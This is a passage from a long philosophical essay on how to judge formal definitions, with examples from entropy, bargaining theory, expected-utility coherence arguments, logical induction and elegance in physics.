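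These rivals can rank two situations differently from Shannon's entropy. Suppose half the users of one website choose the password "123456" and the rest each get a random one of 2²⁰ others, while every user of a second website gets a random one of 1,024 passwords. Shannon's entropy is 11 bits for the first website and 10 for the second. The Rényi entropy with a = 2 is about 2 bits for the first and 10 for the second, which much better reflects how hard it is to guess a user's password in one try. Weighting by p is right for someone who cares about an average over many cases, such as the average length of a message, because each second stage comes up in that proportion of cases. Other notions of uncertainty don't have to use this weighting.

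Shannon's set-up also assumes, beyond his three stated conditions, that H depends only on the probabilities. H therefore assigns the same uncertainty to a forecaster who can't decide between 19° and 20° as to one who can't decide between 0° and 40°. Shannon offered the theorem mainly to make his definitions plausible and said that their real justification would lie in their implications.

### Two theorems about a fair bargain

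Sometimes two uniqueness theorems about the same concept contradict each other. Suppose Ada and Ben each get a utility of 0 if they fail to agree. Ben can get 1 as long as Ada gets no more than 0.5. Above 0.5, each increase in Ada's utility lowers Ben's maximum by twice as much, so if she gets u₁, he can get at most 2(1 − u₁).

In 1950 John Nash proposed axioms for choosing the agreement, and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed different ones. Each list leaves exactly one solution. Three of the axioms are common to both:

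- No other available agreement is better for both people.
- If the problem looks the same with the two people swapped, they get the same.
- Changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility changes the numbers in the answer accordingly, but not the agreement itself.

Nash's remaining axiom is independence, which requires that if some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, it remains the choice. If Ben could get up to 2, u₂ = 2(1 − u₁) would hold for every u₁ from 0 to 1, and the possible agreements would form a triangle. Halving Ben's utilities makes the triangle symmetric, so each person gets 0.5, which is (0.5, 1) in the original units. The actual problem is this triangle with its top cut off. Since (0.5, 1) is still available, it is Nash's solution.

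Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with monotonicity. Roughly, if new options appear but each person's best possible outcome stays the same, neither person should end up with less. A kite-shaped set of agreements with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (⅔, ⅔) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so its solution is (⅔, ⅔). The actual problem contains this kite, and each person's best possible outcome is 1 in both. By monotonicity, both people must get at least ⅔ in the actual problem, and only (⅔, ⅔) allows that.

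| Possible agreements | Nash | Kalai and Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| The whole triangle | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| The triangle with its top cut off | (0.5, 1) | (⅔, ⅔) |
| The kite | (⅔, ⅔) | (⅔, ⅔) |

Each solution breaks the other's axiom. When we expand the kite to the actual problem, Nash's solution cuts Ada's share from ⅔ to ½, although the most she can get for any given share of Ben's never falls, and it rises whenever he gets more than ⅔. When we shrink the whole triangle to the actual problem, Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution cuts Ben's share by ⅓, although the old agreement is still available and we have removed only options that nobody was going to choose.

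Both axioms can be defended without appealing to the result. Independence is natural for an arbitrator who ranks the agreements and takes the best, since removing a worse one doesn't change which is best. Monotonicity is natural for someone who thinks that people's reasonable hopes affect what they can fairly claim. Ben would presumably find the arbitrator more convincing, and Ada would not. The word "fair" covers both ideas, so neither theorem shows that its solution is the only fair one.

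In *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, Rachmilevitch calls a solution "standard" if it satisfies the three common axioms, and notes that Nash's is the only standard solution that is independent and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that is monotonic. The common axioms alone determine the solution for triangles, so the two solutions agree in the first row.

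Both theorems also assume that only utilities matter. If two people dividing a cake and two people dividing an inheritance face the same possible utilities, their agreements must give them the same utilities. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, restates Nash's axioms in terms of actual goods and finds that they no longer single out one solution. To recover uniqueness, he has to add an axiom that people's preferences about unavailable options don't affect the solution. That may be a reasonable axiom, but Nash's version leaves it implicit.

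### The axioms of expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. Its four axioms apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- **Completeness.** The chooser finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- **Transitivity.** If she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, she finds X at least as good as Z.
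- **Independence.** If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if some utility function gives a higher expected value to whichever lottery she prefers. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

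Without continuity, she might refuse any risk of death, however small, for any amount of money. She would then need two numbers for each lottery, and would compare the second only when the first were equal. Without transitivity, she could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no assignment of numbers could represent those preferences.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. In a problem devised by Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u(x) is their utility for $x million, the first choice implies that 0.11u(1) is greater than 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and the second implies the opposite. Theories with a weaker version of independence allow both choices. According to *Representation Theorems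 and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011), such theories predict people's choices better than expected utility does, although some economists disagree.

Without completeness, a chooser can have several utility functions and prefer X to Y only when all of them rank X higher, like a committee that must decide unanimously.

### Arguments that share an axiom

Defenders of expected utility often say that many separate results lead to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has written of "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". The usual claim in the AI safety literature is that certain "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must act like an expected utility maximizer or else risk following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. The philosopher Elliott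 Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, looked up the cited theorems and concluded that none of them proves this claim.

Leonard Savage's theorem goes further by deriving probabilities from preferences instead of taking them as given. But it is still a representation theorem that assumes completeness, transitivity and an axiom similar to independence, and it doesn't involve dominated strategies.

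Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses. If Ada gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. This is an argument that her degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, but it doesn't constrain her preferences. It even assumes that she values a bet at its expected payout. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

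That leaves money pumps, which are sequences of trades that lose money for an agent whose preferences break an axiom. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives one for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But Thornley points out that Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. So the various results agree partly because they start from the same axiom, and a case against completeness weakens almost all of them.

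### Preferences with gaps

An agent faced with two options has to do something, but that doesn't make its preferences complete. It can lack a preference in two ways. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second kind of missing preference a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

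The pump for completeness exploits such a gap. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She swaps them for the album, which she doesn't think is worse, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, which she doesn't think is worse than the album. She is now a dollar poorer. But her preferences didn't require her to make either swap. Thornley suggests that she follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under that policy, she would keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar.

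He proves that this policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. She would have given up the egg and the dollar only if she could expect something she didn't like less. If the policy later forbids an option P and leaves only an option Q that she likes less than P, then by transitivity she also likes Q less than the egg and the dollar. Everything on offer was then worse than what she gave up, so she would not have given it up.

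Gustafsson answers that the rationality of a choice depends only on what is still ahead. If so, the dollar she once had is irrelevant when she chooses between the album and the egg. Thornley replies that a claim about AI systems needs a different premise, namely that advanced systems will in fact ignore options they have turned down. A system that would lose money by ignoring those options has an obvious reason to take them into account.

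Some of the replies to Thornley concerned his title. One commenter said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is plainly a coherence theorem, since it derives a property of agents from principles they might follow. The commenter also challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem foolish. Another suggested a system that would need too many resources to compare everything, and one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Thornley was willing to give up the label, but the claim that agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited remains unproved whatever the theorems are called.

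A better reply is that the agent may come to behave as if her preferences were complete. Someone watching the woman with the album sees her refuse the egg alone, just as she would if she had always ranked the album at least as high as the egg and the dollar together. The more options she turns down, the more she looks like an agent with a complete ranking. Thornley answered that we can't tell from her choices in this sequence what she would do if someone offered her a choice between the egg and the album. Her ranking is also hard to predict, because she might have ended up with the opposite one if she had started with the album. An observer can therefore write down a utility function for her only after the offers have come. Like the utility functions that fit the twitching robot, it would summarize her history without explaining it.

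### Whether a market has a utility function

John Wentworth makes a related point about markets. Alice and Bob together own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. Alice's utility from p peppers and m mushrooms is 2 log p + log m, and Bob's is log p + 2 log m. If Alice owns nearly everything, a mushroom is worth half a pepper to her, so the two of them will accept a stranger's offer of one pepper for one mushroom. If Bob owns nearly everything, a mushroom is worth two peppers to him, and they will refuse. The totals are the same in both cases, so no utility function over the totals can describe this market. Yet nobody can money-pump it, because once Alice and Bob have made all the trades they want with each other, no series of voluntary trades can leave them with less of everything.

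Gaps in a market's preferences can make it miss a certain gain, even if those preferences concern who owns what and not the totals. Suppose the market receives two offers. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would have left Alice two peppers richer and Bob no worse off.

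Clever traders would accept both offers and share the peppers. That is a good objection to treating the gaps as permanent, but the traders must then agree on how to share. A proposed utility function for the whole market therefore depends on how they solve this bargaining problem, which has more than one solution. Wentworth may well be right that many existing systems, including markets and perhaps people, are hard to exploit and still have no single utility function. It is an open question whether competition would push a very capable system to close its gaps, and no theorem in this dispute answers it.

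### Whether the derived structure is real

If an agent satisfies all the axioms, the theorem proves that one can represent it as maximizing expected utility, but not that it has beliefs and desires matching the representation. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to a cash machine, which one can represent as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine a blow to the head that gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler but still acts to keep her safe. Since the theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences, it gives him the same ones as before.

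The representation is also less unique than it sounds. What theorems like Savage's establish is that only one *probability* function fits the agent's preferences in the required way. Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability p with

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2,

which breaks every law of probability but ranks all events in the same order. Ada takes her umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.2. One could equally say that she takes it when her confidence in rain is above −0.75, and that she weighs outcomes by a rule that allows for the odd scale. Both descriptions fit everything she does.

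Another kind of rival keeps both probability and expected utility. On a cloudy morning, Ada's choices fit a one-half chance of rain, but they also fit a one-quarter chance if she cares three times as much about what happens to her when it rains. Savage-style theorems exclude such rivals by assuming that an outcome is worth the same whatever the circumstances. Meacham and Weisberg count this assumption among the theorems' weaknesses.

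The philosopher Lyle Zynda concluded that only the features common to every representation are real. On his view, Ada really thinks rain more likely on cloudy mornings than on clear ones, but it makes no sense to ask how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. Most people would immediately bet on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but would hesitate over whether to bet on Bush or Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence helps to explain the hesitation, and a ranking alone doesn't show how large the difference is.

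Another response is to define an agent's beliefs and desires as whatever the theorem assigns to it. Meacham and Weisberg judge this by Carnap's criteria. The definition is simple and exact, but most people break the axioms and so would have no beliefs or desires. For the few who satisfy them, the advice to maximize expected utility would be empty, because they could not fail to follow it.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that such theorems do not indicate that the derived probabilities are anyone's degrees of belief. He starts instead from dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option that is better whatever happens, and uses it to justify a version of the theory in which probability and utility are basic rather than derived from preferences. This avoids inferring beliefs from choices, but it concerns how an agent ought to choose,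 so someone studying a particular machine still has to examine its internals.

The hesitation over Bush and Cheney suggests how to look, because it is evidence about degrees of belief that doesn't come from which option people choose. Physicists treat the sizes of temperature differences as real, not just the order from cold to hot, because the same differences appear in how much metals expand and how fast heat flows. An engineer who suspects that a trained network has a utility function could similarly look for a quantity inside it that tracks the supposed utilities, change that quantity, and check whether choices she had not used to fit the function shift as the function predicts.

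## Looking for results and uses the definition was not built for

An engineer can test a supposed utility function on choices she did not use to fit it. Similarly, a judge can check whether a definition has results or uses beyond those its designer required. Carnap called this fruitfulness, and it covers several things that are easy to confuse. A definition may have unplanned consequences, which are theorems that nobody built into it. It may solve an outside problem, one that played no part in its design. Or it may attract disinterested reuse by people who would drop it if it stopped helping them.

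A judge can score a definition by listing everything its designer required of it, then striking out each result or use that restates a requirement. The score is whatever remains. The function U, which gives 1 to any history in which the twitching robot follows its policy, has one result, that the robot maximizes it. U was designed to give exactly that result, so nothing remains. For Shannon's entropy, the judge would strike out the theorem that the uncertainties of independent events add up, because it is a special case of the grouping axiom. The list should also include any requirement that led the designer to reject earlier attempts, even if the final definition doesn't include it.

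### Definitions that mathematicians call right

Tappenden's *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* observes that mathematicians make finding the "right" definition a goal of research and can count finding it as a significant advance in knowledge. One of his examples, the Legendre symbol, looks ad hoc. For an odd prime p, the symbol of n is 0 if p divides n, 1 if n leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by p, and −1 otherwise. When p is 7, the nonzero remainders of squares are 1, 2 and 4, so the symbol is 1 for those numbers and −1 for 3, 5 and 6.

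But the three arbitrary-looking values multiply correctly, so the symbol of a product is the product of the symbols. For example, 3 and 5 both have the symbol −1, and their product, 15, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7 and so has the symbol 1. The symbol also gives a compact statement of a surprising law. For two different odd primes, either each is a square relative to the other or neither is, unless both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, in which case exactly one is. For instance, 7 is a square relative to 3, but 3 is not a square relative to 7. Later mathematicians extended the symbol and the law to higher powers and other number systems. Legendre needed only a shorthand for whether a number is a square in this sense, so almost all of these results still count in the scoring.

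On Tappenden's account, mathematicians can only discover that a definition is good after introducing it. His companion chapter, *Mathematical concepts* (2008), connects fruitfulness with naturalness, the philosopher David Lewis's term for what distinguishes properties that mark real divisions between things. The philosopher David Corfield similarly compares mathematical concepts to the natural kinds of science, and asks whether they depend on what people happen to be interested in. Outside problems are useful evidence on this question, because a definition that fitted only its designer's interests would be unlikely to help with other people's problems.

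### Sending messages and placing bets

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon studied how to reproduce at one place a message chosen at another. Suppose a wire randomly flips 11% of the bits sent through it. Sending every bit three times and taking the majority reduces the error rate to about 3.4%, but the message takes three times as long. With this method, the error rate approaches zero only if the transmission speed does too.

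Shannon proved that one can do far better. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information between what goes in and what comes out, over all the ways of choosing the input. For this wire it is 0.5 bits per bit sent. A counting argument shows what that number means:

1. In a block of 1,000 bits, the wire will flip about 110. There are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ likely patterns of flips, so each block sent can arrive in about 2⁵⁰⁰ likely forms.
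2. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks to receive. If the likely forms of different messages must not overlap, there is room for about 2⁵⁰⁰ messages, which is 500 bits' worth.
3. Shannon showed that blocks chosen at random come close to this limit, and that the chance of an error shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer.

Capacity therefore has what engineers call an operational meaning. *The Capacity of the Band-Limited Gaussian Channel* (1966) defines it as the maximum rate at which a channel can transmit information with arbitrarily few errors when long delays are acceptable, and this definition doesn't use entropy. None of Shannon's three requirements for entropy involves errors or codes, so the theorem is an unplanned consequence of them. But the theorem doesn't solve an outside problem, since Shannon was working on communication.

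Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found an outside problem. Suppose a gambler bets on fair coin tosses at even odds, and receives a tip about each toss that is right 80% of the time. If she stakes everything each time, she has an 11% chance of turning $1 into $1,024 in ten bets and an 89% chance of losing it. If she stakes a fraction f of her money, the average logarithm of the factor by which it grows is

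0.8 log₂(1 + f) + 0.2 log₂(1 − f).

This is largest at f = 0.6, where it equals 0.278. If eight of ten tips are right, her dollar becomes 1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ $6.87. The mutual information between the tip and the coin is also 0.278 bits.

Staking 60% on the tipped side has the same effect as putting 80% of her money there and 20% on the other side. Each toss then doubles whatever she put on the winning side, so the average logarithm of the factor by which her money changes is 1 + 0.8 log₂0.8 + 0.2 log₂0.2, which is exactly the mutual information. In the game of guessing a number between 1 and 10, two facts that each gave one bit of information were worth very different sums of money. But for a gambler who keeps reinvesting at fair odds, one bit per bet always means that, in the long run, her money doubles with each bet.

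The gambler uses no code, so this result doesn't depend on Shannon's theorem about errors. Kelly also extended it to unfair odds. Investors and blackjack players, who had little stake in information theory, later adopted his rule for sizing bets. But they can apply the rule without calculating mutual information, so their success supports Kelly's formula more than Shannon's measure.

### A fashionable word

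According to *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, some engineers had already assumed that the transmission rate meant something where no coding was possible, and had designed radar detectors to maximize it. They may have been lucky, but they had no theorem that applied to radar.

Shannon (1956) complained about this kind of borrowing the same year, in *The Bandwagon*. He wrote that information theory had started as a technical tool for communication engineers and had become a scientific bandwagon, partly through its connection with fashionable subjects such as computing and cybernetics. Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes his further warnings that the theory was not necessarily relevant to psychology or economics and had been "sold, if not oversold". Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, later judged most of the papers published on the subject through 1950 irrelevant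 to Shannon's work.

Kelly's result concerns money, so Shannon's warning can't mean that the theory never applies to economic questions. Kelly's use differs from the ones Shannon warned about because it carries over a theorem along with the terms. Suppose an ecologist calculates H from the shares of different species in a wood and calls it the wood's information. H is a reasonable index of variety, but the coding theorem doesn't apply to the wood until somebody identifies a message and a source of errors. A judge can check a case of reuse by removing the theorem and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. If it does, the borrower took only the vocabulary. Many citations of Conant and Ashby's regulator theorem would probably fail this check.

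### Training data from random programs

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an idealized method of predicting any sequence of symbols. It gives each sequence the probability that a computer would print it when given random bits as its program. Random typing has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing a string of 1,000 alternating zeros and ones, but if a 50-bit program prints that string, the computer has at least a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of printing it. Sequences with a simple pattern therefore get much more probability than random typing would give them. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but in theory it predicts about as well as any computable method, apart from a fixed allowance for errors.

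The design was meant to provide that guarantee, so the judge excludes it. The remaining results include an engineering use. Engineers normally pretrain a language model on a lot of human text. Peter Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) instead trains a model on the output of random computations before it sees any real data. Bloem reports that such models can pick up patterns in several kinds of real data without further training, and that larger models do this better. He also reports that, with further training on real data, they learn faster and generalize better than models trained from scratch. The theory gave a reason to try this but could not guarantee success, because its allowance for errors might have been too large for a model of practical size to show any gain.

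This is a good outside problem, but the reuse is less independent than it looks. Bloem has published since 2014 on Kolmogorov complexity, the closely related theory of shortest programs. He builds on *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), co-written by Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, which is based on Solomonoff induction. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) cites Bloem along with a 2026 paper by Aditya Cowsik and colleagues on pretraining with zero data. Citations show that researchers find the idea interesting, but it would be stronger evidence if a company that cared only about the quality of its models paid for the computation.

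### Scoring logical induction

Logical induction is agent theory's best example of a definition with consequences it was not designed to have. It concerns uncertainty about facts that one could in principle work out. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as it does from any statement, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Nobody with limited time to calculate can meet that standard.

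*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Every day the reasoner posts prices, traders buy and sell at them, and a slow process publishes newly proven theorems. A trader exploits the market if her possible losses stay limited while her possible gains grow without limit, counting only outcomes that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit the market. The paper gives an algorithm for such a reasoner.

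They had collected 17 properties that people wanted from a good reasoner about logic, and they say they designed the algorithm to meet only two of them.

| Properties | Status |
|---|---|
| A computer can calculate the probabilities; no efficient trader can exploit them | Built in |
| Logical consistency in the limit; approximate consistency before then; learning from frequencies, such as giving a distant digit of π a 10% chance of being 7 | Proved, but already targets of earlier work |
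| Good calibration; avoiding extreme beliefs without proof, about single sentences and about whole theories; matching Solomonoff induction eventually; approximately Bayesian conditional probabilities; knowing what one believes; trusting one's future beliefs | Proved |
| Becoming certain of a general law after seeing all its instances; running efficiently; thinking hardest about what matters for a decision | Not met |
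| Sensible answers about impossible suppositions; crediting new theories for explaining old evidence | Unclear |

Ten properties therefore follow from two. The proof about extreme beliefs is an example. Suppose the price of a sentence that nobody ever refutes falls towards zero. A trader could buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12½ cents, and so on. She would spend less than a dollar in total, but her possible winnings would grow without limit. Since the criterion rules out such a trader, the price must stay above some positive number. Open-mindedness is not one of the criterion's requirements, though the proof relies on counting possible winnings that may never arrive.

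A stricter judge would exclude more results. Two earlier papers by the same group had each achieved part of the second row by a separate method, and the criterion came out of attempts to combine them. The group would presumably have rejected a candidate without those three properties, which leaves seven. The judge should also give less credit for the inductor's resistance to paradox, because Garrabrant and colleagues built part of it in. The sentence "my price is below 50 cents" is worth buying if its price is below 50 cents and worth selling otherwise, so no price would be stable. They avoid this by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change.

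The remaining results are still impressive for a single condition, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) rightly present self-trust as one of the main ones in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. But the proven properties hold only in the limit or with poor guarantees about how soon they appear. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

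*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, adapts logical induction from beliefs to decisions, which the original work left out. Its agents repeatedly test strategies that are supposed to yield high rewards and follow those that do. The paper also includes results about games between such agents. However, Demski co-authored one of the two earlier papers, so this reuse is only partly disinterested.

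### What reviewers saw in 2016

Outsiders reviewed some of this work just before logical induction appeared. Garrabrant and his co-authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had asked Open Philanthropy for funding. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to evaluate, so it arranged reviews by four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. It asked the reviewers about the quality and novelty of the arguments, how hard the results would be to obtain, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning with limited time to deduce. The advisers also judged how much the work would help with risks from AI.

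Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes five reviews by outsiders. The reviewers were asked whether the methods and results seemed "potentially fruitful". The reviewer of a paper on software that reasons about its own proofs said yes. Both reviewers of *Inductive Coherence*, a paper on respecting logical relations between sentences, left the question blank. Two people reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, which is about learning from results that arrive late. One said no, and the other said it would take much more work to find out.

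One reviewer asked why the properties in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones, and pointed out that its algorithm takes double-exponential time and gives a decision maker no way to tell how good an early estimate is. Another wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older methods didn't. A reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was nontrivial but, apart from the paper on proofs, unimpressive. It compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. It granted $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered.

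MIRI (2016) called the reviews generally negative and most of the criticism reasonable, but said that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* had led directly to logical induction, which was then unpublished. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that neither paper was compelling alone, but said MIRI was interested in the fact that the simple ways of achieving the two aims did not fit together. He answered the complaint about running time by saying that earlier ideal methods could not run at all, so a very slow one was progress.

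Soares had also written down forecasts before the reviews. He gave a 60% chance that outsiders would find *Inductive Coherence* middling and a 20% chance that they would find it good, so he did not make up an excuse afterwards. But MIRI expected a lukewarm reception whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviews were little evidence for or against the work.

If logical induction is an important result, the reviewer who expected no significant future work from *Asymptotic Convergence* was already wrong. The reviewer couldn't have known this, because MIRI had the new result when Open Philanthropy commissioned the outside reviews but had asked for it to be kept confidential. The follow-up also came from the same group, so it shows that the papers were fruitful for MIRI but not whether they were fruitful for anyone else. Open Philanthropy (2017) then gave MIRI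 $3.75 million over three years, largely because a leading machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. One expert's enthusiasm is useful evidence of quality, but it only predicts that the work will be fruitful.

### When the evidence arrives

Kelly's result came eight years after Shannon's theory. The Legendre symbol dates from 1798, and Emil Artin proved the most general reciprocity law in 1927. A funder or a student choosing a topic usually has to decide much sooner. For a new formalism, the main evidence is therefore its unplanned consequences, which anyone can check as soon as the proofs exist.

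For an older formalism, a lack of outside uses is evidence against it only to the extent that people have looked for them. It is a bad sign if thirty engineers have tried a definition of agency on their own systems and gone back to what they used before, but the lack of uses means little if nobody outside the group that invented it has tried. A popular formalism can look better than it is, because it attracts so many attempts that a few will seem to succeed by chance, and people seldom publish the failures. The judge should therefore ask outside users what they tried first, and whether the formalism did better on a problem they were already working on.

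## How far to trust elegance and simplicity

Outside uses of a formalism can take years to appear, and in the meantime people often judge it by its elegance. Elegance can mean at least three things. A theory may make few assumptions, have a short formula, or be natural. Physicists call a theory natural if it fits the facts without needing its parameters set to implausibly exact values, and fine-tuned if it needs such values.

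A theory can have one of these properties without the others. General relativity makes few assumptions, and its main equation fits on one line. But the equation contains the cosmological constant, whose measured value is many orders of magnitude smaller than particle physics would suggest, so the theory does badly on naturalness.

### The record in physics

In 1928 Paul Dirac found a short equation for the electron that obeyed both quantum mechanics and special relativity. It implied the electron's spin, which physicists had until then added by hand. It also had unwanted extra solutions, which Dirac interpreted in 1931 as a particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson found that particle in 1932. General relativity, published in 1915, accounted for the shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. It also predicted how far the Sun bends starlight,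 and astronomers measured roughly that amount during the eclipse of 1919.

Other elegant theories failed. In 1596 Johannes Kepler argued that there were six planets because there are exactly five regular solids, one to fit between each pair of neighboring planets' spheres. The tetrahedron, which he placed between Mars and Jupiter, fits well. Its outer sphere is 3 times as wide as its inner one, and by modern figures Jupiter's least distance from the Sun is 2.97 times Mars's greatest. But the dodecahedron between Earth and Mars requires a ratio of 1.26, and the real one is 1.36. The theory also had no place for a seventh planet, which William Herschel discovered in 1781.

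In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are knotted vortices in the ether. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that a vortex in a frictionless fluid never breaks up, which would explain why atoms last, and different knots would explain the different elements. Nobody could derive the properties of the elements from the idea, and physicists dropped it, though it prompted the first tables of knots.

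In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow combined three of the four forces of nature in the simplest mathematical structure that could hold them. Their theory implied that protons decay, with an average lifetime of at most roughly 10³¹ years. 3,000 tonnes of water contain about 10³³ protons, so about a hundred should decay each year. A detector in an Ohio salt mine found no sign of these decays in the early 1980s, and later experiments have put the lifetime for the theory's favoured kind of decay above 10³⁴ years.

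Naturalness led many physicists to expect that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would find supersymmetric particles. Quantum effects contribute to the mass of the Higgs boson. If the present theory holds up to the highest energies physicists consider, these contributions are so large that another term must cancel them to about thirty decimal places. Supersymmetry gives each known particle a partner that cancels its contribution, but the cancellation gets worse as the partners get heavier. Physicists therefore expected partners not far above 100 GeV, about a hundred times the mass of a proton, as *Prospects for supersymmetry at high luminosity LHC* (2025) explains. The collider has found none, and its searches suggest that most partners, if they exist, are heavier than about 1,000 GeV.

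### Why these cases don't give a hit rate

Judging whether elegance predicts success requires counting all the elegant and clumsy theories that anyone proposed, including those that failed so early that nobody remembers them. If 10 of 200 elegant theories and 50 of 1,000 clumsy ones succeeded, both kinds would have a 5% success rate and elegance would be no guide, though a lecturer could still list ten beautiful successes. Such lists seldom include the Standard Model of particle physics, which has about twenty parameters that physicists must measure, although it is among the best-tested theories in science.

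Success can also make a theory look elegant, because people polish the theories they use. James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in 1865 as twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside later condensed them into the four that students now admire. Elegance has a mixed record as a guide even in general relativity. Einstein disliked the cosmological constant partly because he found it ugly, and he dropped it in 1931. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and the constant is the simplest explanation they have.

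### Where taste comes from

The philosopher James McAllister argued in *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996) that scientists come to find beautiful whatever features their successful theories have had. On this view, taste partly reflects which kinds of theory have worked before, so it is least reliable when a subject needs a new kind. For example, astronomers had built their models from circles for two thousand years, and Galileo never accepted Kepler's ellipses. If McAllister is right, taste deserves less weight in agent theory than in physics, because agent theory has few empirical successes to learn it from.

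Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist, argued in *Lost in Math* (2018) that a preference for beautiful theories had misled particle physics for decades. Part of her argument is that calling a parameter's value implausible requires knowing how likely the other values were, which nobody knows. Suppose a parameter lies between 0 and 1 and turns out to be below 0.001. The chance of this was one in a thousand if all values were equally likely, but 90% if all powers of ten down to 10⁻³⁰ were equally likely. Similarly, a critic in *Particle physics* (2025) calls the dislike of fine-tuning "an emotional or aesthetic argument, not a physical one".

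Defenders of naturalness can point to successes. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used this kind of reasoning to estimate the mass of the charm quark, and later that year experimenters found the particle with a mass close to their estimate. *Cosmological consequences of spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2025) describes naturalness as a powerful tool for discovery that may stop working at higher energies. Supersymmetry still accounts for most of the gap between the Higgs mass and the highest energies, according to *The Super-Composite Higgs* (2026), although known solutions with new particles near the Higgs mass now generally need tuning worse than one part in a hundred.

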